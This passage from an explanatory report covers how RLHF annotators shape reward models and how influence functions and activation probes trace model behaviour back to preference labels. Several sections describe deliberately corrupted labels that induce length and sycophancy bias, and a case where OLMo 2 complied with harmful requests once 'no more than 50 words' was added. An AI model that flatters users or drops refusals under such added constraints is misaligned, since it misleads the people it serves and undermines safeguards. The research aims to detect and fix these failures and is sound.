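OpenAI's researchers also tested directly whether other annotators would choose differently. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the people they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of people in the group left out. Changing the annotators therefore lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on average. But all of these people came from the same vendors, and an average over mostly ordinary writing tasks could hide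 larger differences in a category with few labels.

### Models can recognise a busy annotator

If a model can tell annotators apart, it can learn each person's habits instead of a general rule. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this with BERT, an early language model, on three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. When they gave BERT the ID of each example's author, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and by less than two points on the other two datasets, CommonsenseQA and MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance.

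BERT could also identify a question's author without being given the annotator's ID. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. For the five annotators who wrote the most CommonsenseQA questions, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. It did much worse on MNLI, where the writing was less concentrated among a few annotators, and no F1 score reached 0.5.

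Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other datasets, accuracy fell in about half of the tests.

Those authors might have written harder questions. To check, the researchers held out all the examples from one of the busiest authors at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data. BERT's accuracy on that author's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few examples would not have made hard questions easy, so BERT had apparently done worse before because it hadn't learned the authors' habits. On MNLI, the extra examples made little difference.

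The crowdworkers Geva and colleagues studied wrote whole sentences, which reveal more about a person than a choice between two answers does. But HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote the prompts as well as choosing between answers, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn to associate each person's phrasing with that person's preferences. It would then look accurate on a random test set, which contains the same people, and do worse for everyone else. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on annotators who contributed nothing to the training set. In a cell with three annotators, this usually means finding new ones.

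### Whether social groups choose differently

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also reports a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, for example traditional and secular ones. A third balanced them, and the fourth was a Llama model's normal answer.

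In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. Recruiting annotators from more countries would therefore not be enough if those from each country happened to think alike. The researchers also asked 21 models the same questions, and the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The survey used answers written to differ in values, so it shows how much people can disagree. Ordinary pairs of answers would probably divide them less.

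PRISM and Community Alignment record the annotator behind each label, so groups can be compared. In PRISM, whose annotators came from 75 countries, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found that the ranking of the 21 models depended on whom they asked. However, only one annotator judged each PRISM prompt, usually the person who had written it. If two groups favour different models, they may have different preferences or they may have asked about different things. Community Alignment avoids this problem for 2,582 of its prompts by having at least ten people judge each one.

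DICES, a dataset of safety ratings by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), has far more overlap between annotators. In the larger of its two parts, 60 to 70 people in the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed the ratings and found that gender and ethnicity had strong effects in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A developer who balances annotators by gender and by ethnicity separately could miss such an effect. However, the DICES raters judged whether an answer was safe, not which of two answers was better.

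Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on different groups' judgments. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts related to gender, so nobody supplied more than a tiny share of the data. They used five-point scales to rate qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training.

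Ali and colleagues controlled for the raters' other characteristics and reported that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally measures changes in odds. If these are changes in odds, the differences are smaller than they sound. A 44% increase in odds would raise the chance of a rating above some level from 50% to 59%, and an 18% decrease would lower it from 50% to 45%.

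The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
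| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with the untrained model. The difference between using women's ratings and using men's was about a seventh as large.

Combining the ratings differently had a larger effect. Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating, but by 0.158 when they replaced each answer's ratings with the majority view. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because averaging the ratings, which also leaves one per answer, reduced toxicity by 0.229. The minority's ratings therefore seem to have contained useful information.

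Black and conservative participants gave the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Training on generous ratings of ordinary answers may change a model less. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those white and liberal raters would give. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't rule out such a bias.

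### Differences within groups

In the same study, people in the same group still disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.38 among women and the same among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. Across all the qualities, raters gave the same answer different scores in 85% of cases, although a one-point difference was enough to count.

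An annotator's demographic group is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular item. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues built models to predict how individual annotators would rate toxic content. Adding the annotators' demographic characteristics did not significantly improve the predictions.

This is a serious objection to judging an annotator pool by its demographics, but small group differences can still matter. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 9 points in how often they choose the referral, and individuals vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the Swahili example. Group membership then explains only about 5% of the variation between people. But if the groups choose the referral 54.5% and 45.5% of the time, the majority choice depends on which group the developer hires. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that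 gives both answers equally often, policy training would produce a model that gives the referral 86% of the time if the first group supplied the labels and 14% if the second did.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova's reward models memorised the labels of annotators without higher education, which is a sign of the same problem. A group can differ enough to affect what a reward model learns even if nobody could predict an individual member's choice.

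### Asking other people to judge a thin cell

An auditor worried about the Swahili cell can have new annotators judge its 40 pairs. If ten Swahili speakers each judge every pair without seeing the recorded labels, the effective number of annotators is 10, and the typical error in the share falls from 18 points to about 7.

The new labels also show whether the original annotator was unusual. For each of the ten new annotators, the auditor counts how often that person disagreed with the majority of the other nine, leaving out ties. The auditor then does the same for the person who gave 32 of the original labels, using only those 32 pairs. If the new annotators typically disagree with the majority on 6 of these pairs and the original annotator does so on 15, the original annotator's labels are a poor guide to what others want. If the original annotator also disagrees on 6, the cell has too few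 annotators but its labels are probably representative.

Testing whether two social groups differ takes many more people. With one judgment per person, an auditor would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference. That is realistic for major topics in common languages but not for most thin cells, where it makes more sense to test whether individuals differ.

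The new annotators should follow the original instructions. Otherwise a change in the result could come from the wording of the task.

### When a small panel is appropriate

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether a small pool of annotators is a problem depends on their role. Annotators may be applying the designers' own preferences to more cases than the designers could judge themselves, which Coyne calls extension. They may be providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how a model should behave because they represent the public.

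Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI's researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a rough cut-off when hiring annotators. For extension, a small team of like-minded annotators makes sense. Ouyang and colleagues also kept the team small to communicate closely with its members. But such a team can't also speak for the public. Coyne thinks that would require random or representative selection.

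Coyne recommends dividing a judgment into parts and choosing annotators for each. A single label for the better answer mixes factual correctness with usefulness. Whether a dose of paracetamol is correct is a question of fact, and two pharmacists could answer it better than 200 crowdworkers. But only parents facing a referral to a distant clinic can say how useful they would find it.

Developers have increasingly turned to experts for help with sensitive subjects. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said more than 170 clinicians had helped improve its answers on mental health, partly by writing ideal responses and rating the safety of the models' answers. The clinicians judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors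 had in 2022, so expertise didn't remove disagreement.

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' outputs over 600,000 times, across 30 areas. Each physician therefore gave about 2,300 judgments on average. If each had worked in only one area, there would have been about nine physicians per area. That may be plenty for checking a dose, but it is a small group to decide how cautious a model should be with millions of people.

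Prolific annotators may be better at the work, since they have had more practice, and Bai and colleagues chose theirs for the quality of their writing. This is another defence of small pools, but practice mainly makes people more consistent, which reduces the error that comes from chance. In the Swahili cell, removing all of that error would lower the typical error only from 18 points to 16. The rest comes from the annotators' own preferences, which may be just as strong in a careful person.

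Ganguli and colleagues found that some red-teamers were much more effective than others. When they reanalysed the data to account for these differences and for how much work each person had done, their main results about which models were hardest to attack didn't change significantly. This is reassuring about the comparison between models, but it doesn't test whether a reward model trained on other people's choices would have learned to score harm differently.

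### Datasets that omit annotator identities

These checks are possible only if a dataset records who gave each label. HH-RLHF, still one of the most widely used preference datasets, has no annotator IDs. Ganguli and colleagues collected their demographic survey anonymously, so they couldn't test whether a worker's background affected the attacks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names PRISM and Chatbot Arena as preference datasets that keep user labels.

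Privacy isn't a good reason to leave out IDs altogether. A random number for each annotator is enough to calculate the effective number of annotators in every cell and to prevent the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets. Comparing social groups requires more personal information, but a developer could store that separately and publish only group totals.

If a dataset has no annotator IDs, an auditor can ask the developer or vendor how many annotators labelled each important cell and the largest share of its labels that came from one person. If one person gave 80% of a cell's labels, the cell's effective number of annotators can't be above 1.6, however many others contributed.

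### Did annotators' English give chatbots "delve"?

The word "delve" is a well-known test of how much annotators' habits affect a model's behaviour. ChatGPT used the word much more often than most people do, and it became common in scientific abstracts after the chatbot's release. In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that annotators in Africa might have favoured answers that sounded normal to them. He wrote that AI companies outsource much of their annotation to African countries, and that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

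Some evidence suggests that preference training contributes to the overuse of such words. Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025) identified 21 words that had probably become more common in abstracts because of language models. It found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data explained the overuse, but comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback. Their *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) imitated the labelling process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words.

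The evidence for the regional part of the explanation is much weaker. People in the first paper's online experiment seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, so a general preference for this vocabulary may not extend to "delve", its most famous example. OpenAI's best-known African annotators were the workers in Kenya whom *Time* reported on in 2023. They labelled violent and abusive text for a safety filter, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

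The available evidence doesn't suggest that OpenAI's preference annotators came from Nigeria either. When the company surveyed its InstructGPT contractors, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About 5% were Zimbabwean, and the results listed no Nigerians or Kenyans. However, only 19 of about 40 contractors replied, and other people may have labelled the data for ChatGPT.

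The regional explanation may also be unnecessary. Suppose annotators everywhere chose the answer with the more formal word 52% of the time. With β at 0.1, policy training would raise that word's share from 50% to 69%. A preference too slight to notice in conversation could therefore produce a conspicuous habit, whichever variety of English the annotators spoke.

A dataset that recorded annotators' countries could settle the question. Researchers would give annotators in Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines and the United States the same pairs of answers, identical except that one used "delve" and the other "explore" or "look into". If only the African annotators favoured "delve", and models trained on their labels used it more than models trained on the other annotators' labels, Hern's explanation would be well supported. If all four groups favoured it about equally, replacing the annotators would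 not have removed the word.

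## Tracing a behaviour back to the labels that caused it

Training a second model on other people's labels would show whether the original annotators caused a habit such as the overuse of "delve". Repeating this for every annotator, let alone every label, would be impractical. Data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible for it, and most try to avoid retraining. Researchers who study preference labels have mainly used influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how much a chosen quantity would change if one training label counted slightly more or less, and this estimate is called the label's influence score.

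### What an influence score measures

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model tells Swahili-speaking parents a paracetamol dose. The auditor first needs a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training that defines the behaviour in question. It might contain 50 medication questions for which a pharmacist preferred the referral to a health worker. The auditor adds up the reward model's loss on these pairs, here called φ, and calculates for each training label i

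influence on φ = −(∇φ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

The last factor, ∇ℓᵢ, is the label gradient. It has one number for each of the model's parameters, giving the rate at which the label's own loss would change if that parameter changed. For the Bradley-Terry loss it equals

∇ℓᵢ = −(1 − p) · ∇( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the recorded choice. Labels that contradict the model therefore tend to have the largest gradients.

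H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained model. When few labels bear on a choice, the loss curves only gently, so the inverse H⁻¹ is large and one label can move the model a long way. Adding labels that bear on the same choice makes the curve sharper and shrinks H⁻¹, until one label can hardly move the model. H⁻¹ is therefore the part of the formula that reflects how well the dataset covers a question.

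The first factor, ∇φ, is the validation gradient, which gives the parameter changes that would raise the loss on the pharmacist's pairs. A label with a positive score makes the model worse by the pharmacist's standard, and one with a negative score makes it better. To predict the effect of removing a label, the auditor reverses the sign. The formula also works with the DPO loss.

An isolated cell with one adjustable gap shows how accurate the estimate is. In the table, the quantity of interest is the gap itself, and extreme scores carry the same small penalty as before.

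| Labels for A and B | Label removed | Estimated change in the gap | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | one of the 600 | −0.0017 | −0.0017 |
| 22 and 18 | one of the 22 | −0.045 | −0.046 |
| 1 and 0 | the only label | −0.69 | −1.63 |

The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the trained model, which works well for small changes. Removing the only label in a cell is a large change, and the estimate captures less than half of the effect. Influence scores are therefore least accurate in cells with few labels, where single labels matter most. The lone label still ranks far above the others, so the scores can help identify labels worth checking even though they can't accurately measure the effect of removing them.

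### Shortcuts and their costs

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with eight billion parameters, that makes 64 quintillion entries, which would fill about 256 million terabytes. Researchers usually shrink the Hessian with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained 42 million such weights, and their Hessian would still have filled about 7,000 terabytes.

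They used DataInf, an approximation that avoids building the Hessian. It treats the Hessian as an average of simple pieces, one for each training label, and averages the inverses of the pieces instead of inverting the average. This generally gives a different result. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 3 is 0.5, but the average of their inverses is 0.67. The worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so DataInf suits LoRA better than full training.

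Storing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons would take 15.6 terabytes, so Min and colleagues compressed each one, reducing the total to 24 gigabytes. Their method shuffles the 42 million numbers in a gradient, gives each a random sign and adds them up in 65,536 bins, which roughly preserves the products between gradients that DataInf uses. Compression took 11 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds, compared with 29 hours for ordinary DataInf. The compressed version detected biased labels about as well as ordinary DataInf.

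Two slower methods keep more of the curvature. The conjugate gradient method iteratively computes the product of the inverse Hessian and a validation gradient without storing the Hessian, but it has to start again for each validation gradient. EK-FAC approximates each layer's Hessian with two much smaller matrices and ignores interactions between layers.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, approximates the trained model with a linear one that uses the trained model's gradients as features. It compresses those gradients with random projections and averages the results over several trained models. It keeps a simplified form of curvature, but requires extra training runs.

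TracIn drops the Hessian. It multiplies the gradient of each training example by the validation gradient at several points during training and adds up the products. LESS uses a similar comparison, adjusted for the way the Adam optimiser scales its steps. It takes the gradients from a LoRA model trained on a small sample, typically 5% of the data. A cell with 40 labels would contribute about two labels to that sample.

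A score that leaves out the Hessian can miss uneven coverage completely. In the cell split 600 to 400, a majority label has a gradient of size 0.4 at the end of training. The lone label's gradient is 0.16, because the model has fitted that label closely. A score based on gradients alone would rank the majority label higher, although removing the lone label moves the gap in its cell nearly 1,000 times as far.

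### Finding biased labels in HH-RLHF

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores could identify labels they had corrupted on purpose. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpful portion of HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer was marked as preferred. In a second set of 15,000, they reversed 4.17% so that the more sycophantic answer was marked as preferred, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate sycophancy. They trained a reward model on each set, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

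One validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter answer, and the other contained 171 pairs in which they had chosen the less sycophantic one. Labels that raised the loss on these pairs were the suspected causes of the bias toward longer or more sycophantic answers.

Influence scores had an AUC of 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, where guessing would give 0.5. Detectors based on the reward model's confidence, or on distances between its internal representations, reached 0.62 at best. Influence scores also detected more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

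With an AUC of 0.80, an auditor still has many labels to check. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, the detector would also flag 34% of the intact ones. Of the about 5,500 labels flagged, one in seven would be reversed. For sycophancy, about one in sixteen flagged labels would be reversed. Influence scores can shorten the list of labels that people have to check, but deleting everything above a cut-off would remove mostly sound data.

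The more practical test used HH-RLHF's original labels. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the recorded choices.

| Pairs judged | Judges disagreed with the label | Judges agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length bias | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for sycophancy bias | 55 | 36 | 9 |
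| Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Min and colleagues call the labels in the second column mislabelled, and some plainly were, because the chosen answer contained false information. Others may reflect differences in taste. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs, and here the judges rejected a third of the random labels in the sycophancy set. Comparing the flagged pairs with the random ones therefore gives better evidence than either count alone.

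Reversing the most suspicious labels and retraining changed the reward model in the expected direction. The table shows the results for length.

| Training labels | Accuracy where the shorter answer won | Accuracy where the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Corrupted, top 3.28% reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| Corrupted, top 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Corrupted, top 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
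| Original | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Reversing as many labels as the researchers had corrupted brought the model close to one trained on the original labels. Reversing more made it better than that model on short answers but worse on long ones, so the procedure had begun to create the opposite bias. Even the model trained on the original labels got only about 49% of the full validation set (both groups combined) right, which is strangely low. The influence scores also came from the pairs in the middle column, so a gain there was partly to be expected.

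### Alice and Bob

Influence scores might also help annotators improve. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert, Alice, who could label only a few pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who could label thousands. Both judged an answer by a weighted sum of its scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which real annotators had given in the HelpSteer2 dataset. They differed only in their weights, with Alice weighting verbosity at −0.33 and one version of Bob weighting it at 3.

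Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice labelled about 430. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated how each one affected the model's loss on Alice's. They split Bob's labels at the median effect into a helpful half and a harmful half, then fitted a linear classifier that used the four scores to predict which half a label belonged to. The classifier's weights became Bob's new weights.

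Averaged over five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose from 73% to about 89%, and the accuracy of the reward model trained on Bob's labels rose by 2.2 percentage points. Two methods based on distances between examples made Bob worse. Fifty of Alice's labels were enough to get most of the benefit.

The simulation assumes that Alice and Bob agree perfectly on how correct or verbose each answer is and disagree only on how much that matters. Real annotators may think a false statement is true, and changing their weights won't correct that. A real annotator in Bob's position also couldn't absorb 8,218 scores and recalculate four weights. Min and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest that people would more plausibly learn from a few of the most and least influential examples, but they didn't test this in the experiment.

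### Pruning a preference dataset

Reversing labels requires confidence that they are wrong, so a more cautious developer might delete suspect labels instead. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried this on human comparisons of short summaries. They kept about 8,500 comparisons and removed the original posts to save computation, so the reward model judged the summaries without seeing the posts. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA and used the conjugate gradient method to score every label against 100 validation pairs.

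Deleting the worst 10% of labels and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 test pairs. It did work better than deleting a random 10%. Deleting the worst 15% left accuracy about the same as with the full dataset.

Their comparison with plain gradient similarity, which ignores the Hessian, was more surprising. Gradient similarity was no better than chance at finding harmful labels but better than influence scores at finding helpful ones. Deleting the 30% of labels that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced the retrained model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the 30% that influence scores ranked as most helpful reduced it to about 56%. The two rankings largely overlapped on the worst labels but hardly at all on the best.

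Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that harmful labels contradict a consensus in the data, and that telling how surprising the contradiction is requires the Hessian. This fits the role of curvature in the isolated cell, but they tested one small dataset and present the explanation as speculation.

### Tracing changes in bias, truthfulness and privacy

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) used attribution to explain side effects of training on HH-RLHF. It tested four models with up to seven billion parameters before and after this training. On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions, but they also agreed with stereotypes 150% more often, answered factual questions 25% less accurately and leaked 12% more private information. Toxicity barely changed.

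Li and colleagues calculated influence separately for each training stage. In the first, the model learned to imitate the chosen answers. Reinforcement learning uses no labels directly, so they traced its effects through the reward model's loss. For DPO, they used the DPO loss. Most of the increase in stereotyping came from the imitation stage, before the model had learned from any comparison. An annotator's choice can therefore affect a model twice, first by selecting text for it to copy and then by changing how the reward model scores answers.

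One suspect label was for a question asking whether blonde people are really dumb. The chosen answer said that some stereotypes are well-founded, and the rejected one avoided the point. The researchers had picked such examples by hand and then checked that their influence scores looked sensible. They did not report removing the labels and retraining, so these scores are hypotheses about the cause. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the gap between two responses' scores but not in the weights of a neural network, so the researchers' appeal to convex losses does not establish that the method is sound.

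*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies attribution to the reinforcement learning stage and describes the model's responses with a 32-feature sparse autoencoder like the one in WIMHF. Such a method can show which of its own answers the model learned a behaviour from. An auditor would still have to find the labels that led the reward model to score those answers highly.

### Probes instead of gradients

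Methods that compare a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, take less compute. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, applied this approach to a real failure. Before DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words".

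Goodfire's researchers collected 150 harmful requests with this kind of added instruction that the earlier version refused and the later one complied with. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences into a single direction, called a probe. They calculated a similar difference between the accepted and the rejected answer in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and scored each pair by the cosine similarity between its difference and the probe.

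The highest-ranked pairs mostly contained a refusal and an answer that complied with a harmful or explicit request, with the compliant answer labelled as preferred. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63%. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for a version of LESS adapted to DPO and $500 for an AI judge. Both other methods reduced harmful answers less than the probe at this scale, although they did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

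This is some of the strongest evidence that preference labels caused a specific harmful behaviour, because the researchers changed the labels and the behaviour changed too. The 30,000 pairs make up 8% of the dataset, so this isn't a case of a handful of labels deciding the outcome. However, a single AI rater supplied every label, since GPT-4o graded all the answers and the one with the highest grade was accepted.

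Goodfire also looked for the source of the harmful answers. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing every pair that included a response from any of four of them reduced the behaviour by 84%. But four ways of ranking the data produced four different lists of the worst models, so an auditor who used only one ranking might have confidently blamed the wrong model.

Other work suggests the failure is common. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on two open preference datasets, one with about 260,000 pairs, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. *Where do LLM values come from* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B became safer during its two rounds of imitation training and less safe during DPO.

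Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine probes with influence functions. They replace the validation gradient with the gradient of a concept's activation, where the concept can be represented by a probe for "evil" answers or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In one example, a model gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The new method traced it to data about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

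This method took as long as ordinary influence functions, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. Measuring how strongly each example activated the probe took 57 seconds and often worked just as well. This shortcut sometimes failed when the training examples looked nothing like the behaviour, for example when training on mistakes in school mathematics made a model more malicious. Methods that used gradients were more reliable in those cases.

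### Adding up scores for annotators and cells

An auditor can add up the influence scores of single labels to get a score for an annotator, a cell or a vendor. With annotator IDs, the auditor can total the scores of each person's labels in each cell. Dividing each total by the number of labels gives an average, which helps separate people who affect the model because they label a lot from those whose individual choices have unusual effects.

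The sum of the scores is a reasonable estimate when the labels make up a small part of the evidence on a question, but it can be badly wrong when they make up most of it. Suppose a cell has ten labels, all for A, and a fitted gap of 3.36. Each label has a small score because the other nine would support the same conclusion without it. The scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.79 in the gap if all ten are removed, but the gap would actually fall to zero.

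Labels that offset each other cause a different error. In the Swahili cell that split 22 to 18, suppose the person who gave 32 of the 40 labels chose the dose 20 times and the referral 12 times. Removing the 20 dose labels is predicted to change the gap by −0.90, and removing the 12 referral labels by +0.66, for a total of −0.24. The gap would then drop from 0.20 to −0.04, and with β at 0.1 the trained model would still give a dose 39% of the time. But the other two people chose the dose only twice in eight comparisons. With their labels alone, the gap would be −1.03 and the model would almost never give a dose.

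The estimate fails because it uses the Hessian for all 40 labels, when only eight would remain once the annotator's are removed, and each would count about five times as much as before. An auditor can avoid the problem by retraining without that annotator's labels. In the invented dataset, testing each of the 20 people who gave 80% of the labels would take 20 training runs, while testing every label would take 100,000. Influence scores can help choose which people to test first.

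Scores can also cancel when summed across cells. An annotator who moves the model towards doses in Swahili and towards referrals in English may have a total near zero while strongly affecting the model in both languages. Reporting the positive and negative scores separately for each cell reveals these effects.

The averages in Li and colleagues' paper have a related weakness, because every score was divided by the largest in the dataset before averaging. If one label scores ten times as high as any other, the average can't be much above 0.1. They note that a low average usually means a few examples drive most of the change, so an auditor who treated low averages as harmless would overlook the most concentrated cases.

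### Whether the scores survive retraining

Researchers have doubted influence functions for almost as long as they have used them in deep learning. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates could be fairly accurate for shallow networks but were often wrong for deeper ones. Kowal and colleagues list further problems from research on language. The highest-scoring examples often just share words with the test question, and keyword search did as well or better on one task that involved tracing facts to their sources. In larger language models, high scores have sometimes accompanied negligible changes in behaviour.

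The benchmark DATE-LM (2025) compared attribution methods on several language model tasks and found that none was best on all of them. Goodfire points out that such benchmarks rely on deliberately poisoned data. Planted examples tend to stand out, which may make attribution look easier than it is.

Retraining is the most direct test, and it has given mixed results. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B to imitate 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth made no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They averaged each filtering result over 12 training runs, so these differences are unlikely to be noise. They also sorted the data into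 ten groups by influence score and trained on each separately. Groups with higher scores generally produced more harmful models, so the scores were informative throughout the range.

Gradient similarity needs less compute than EK-FAC and did nearly as well in this experiment. That is reassuring, but the examples were all of one kind, so uneven coverage could hardly have affected the result. The scores also worked best on the model they were calculated on, so an auditor who calculates influence on a small open model can't assume that the same labels matter most in a larger commercial one.

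Finding the bad examples and finding the influential ones turned out to be different tasks. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier called WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.92 for EK-FAC. But it was no better than EK-FAC at choosing which examples to remove. The AUCs that Min and colleagues report therefore measure how well influence scores detect altered labels, which isn't quite the same as how well those scores measure a label's effect.

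Rosser and Lee got much less encouraging results in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They trained an earlier version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples of ordinary assistant answers and studied seven habits it picked up, including using bold text, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

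Fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned feelings or concerns together with the word "valid", but the model kept calling feelings or concerns valid even after 10% of the data was removed. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not make bold text less common in its answers. Most of the habits appeared even when the model was trained only on programming problems. Rosser and Lee think the model had probably learned these habits earlier, as part of a general idea of how an assistant behaves, and that almost any further training could bring them out. If so, searching for the responsible labels fails because no particular labels caused the habits.

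Refusal, by contrast, didn't increase when the model trained only on programming data. It fell when the researchers removed the highest-ranked examples and returned when they added such examples to the programming data. This agrees with Goodfire's success in changing refusals by changing preference labels, and suggests that refusals are a good place for an auditor to start.

The two groups seem to disagree about EK-FAC, but the number of bad examples left after filtering may explain the difference. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and removed the 6,000 with the highest scores. EK-FAC lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.7% to 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% from random removal, while filtering with an AI judge lowered it to zero. EK-FAC had left 1,751 bad examples in place, and Paulo and colleagues found that about 300 were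 enough to produce the full effect. When hundreds of examples train the same behaviour, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept.

Most of these retraining tests concern examples for a model to imitate, not preference labels. The main exception is Goodfire's experiment, which covers one behaviour in one dataset. None of the tests deliberately varied the number of labels or annotators in a cell, so the accuracy of influence scores in thin cells is largely untested.

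### A few labels that define harm

Every influence score depends on the validation set, which is usually small. Min and colleagues found that detection of length bias stopped improving after about 50 examples, and detection of sycophancy after about 100. Such small sets make expert review practical, but if one expert labels all 50 pairs, that person alone sets the standard by which the auditor judges all 15,000 training labels, and each choice makes up about 2% of it.

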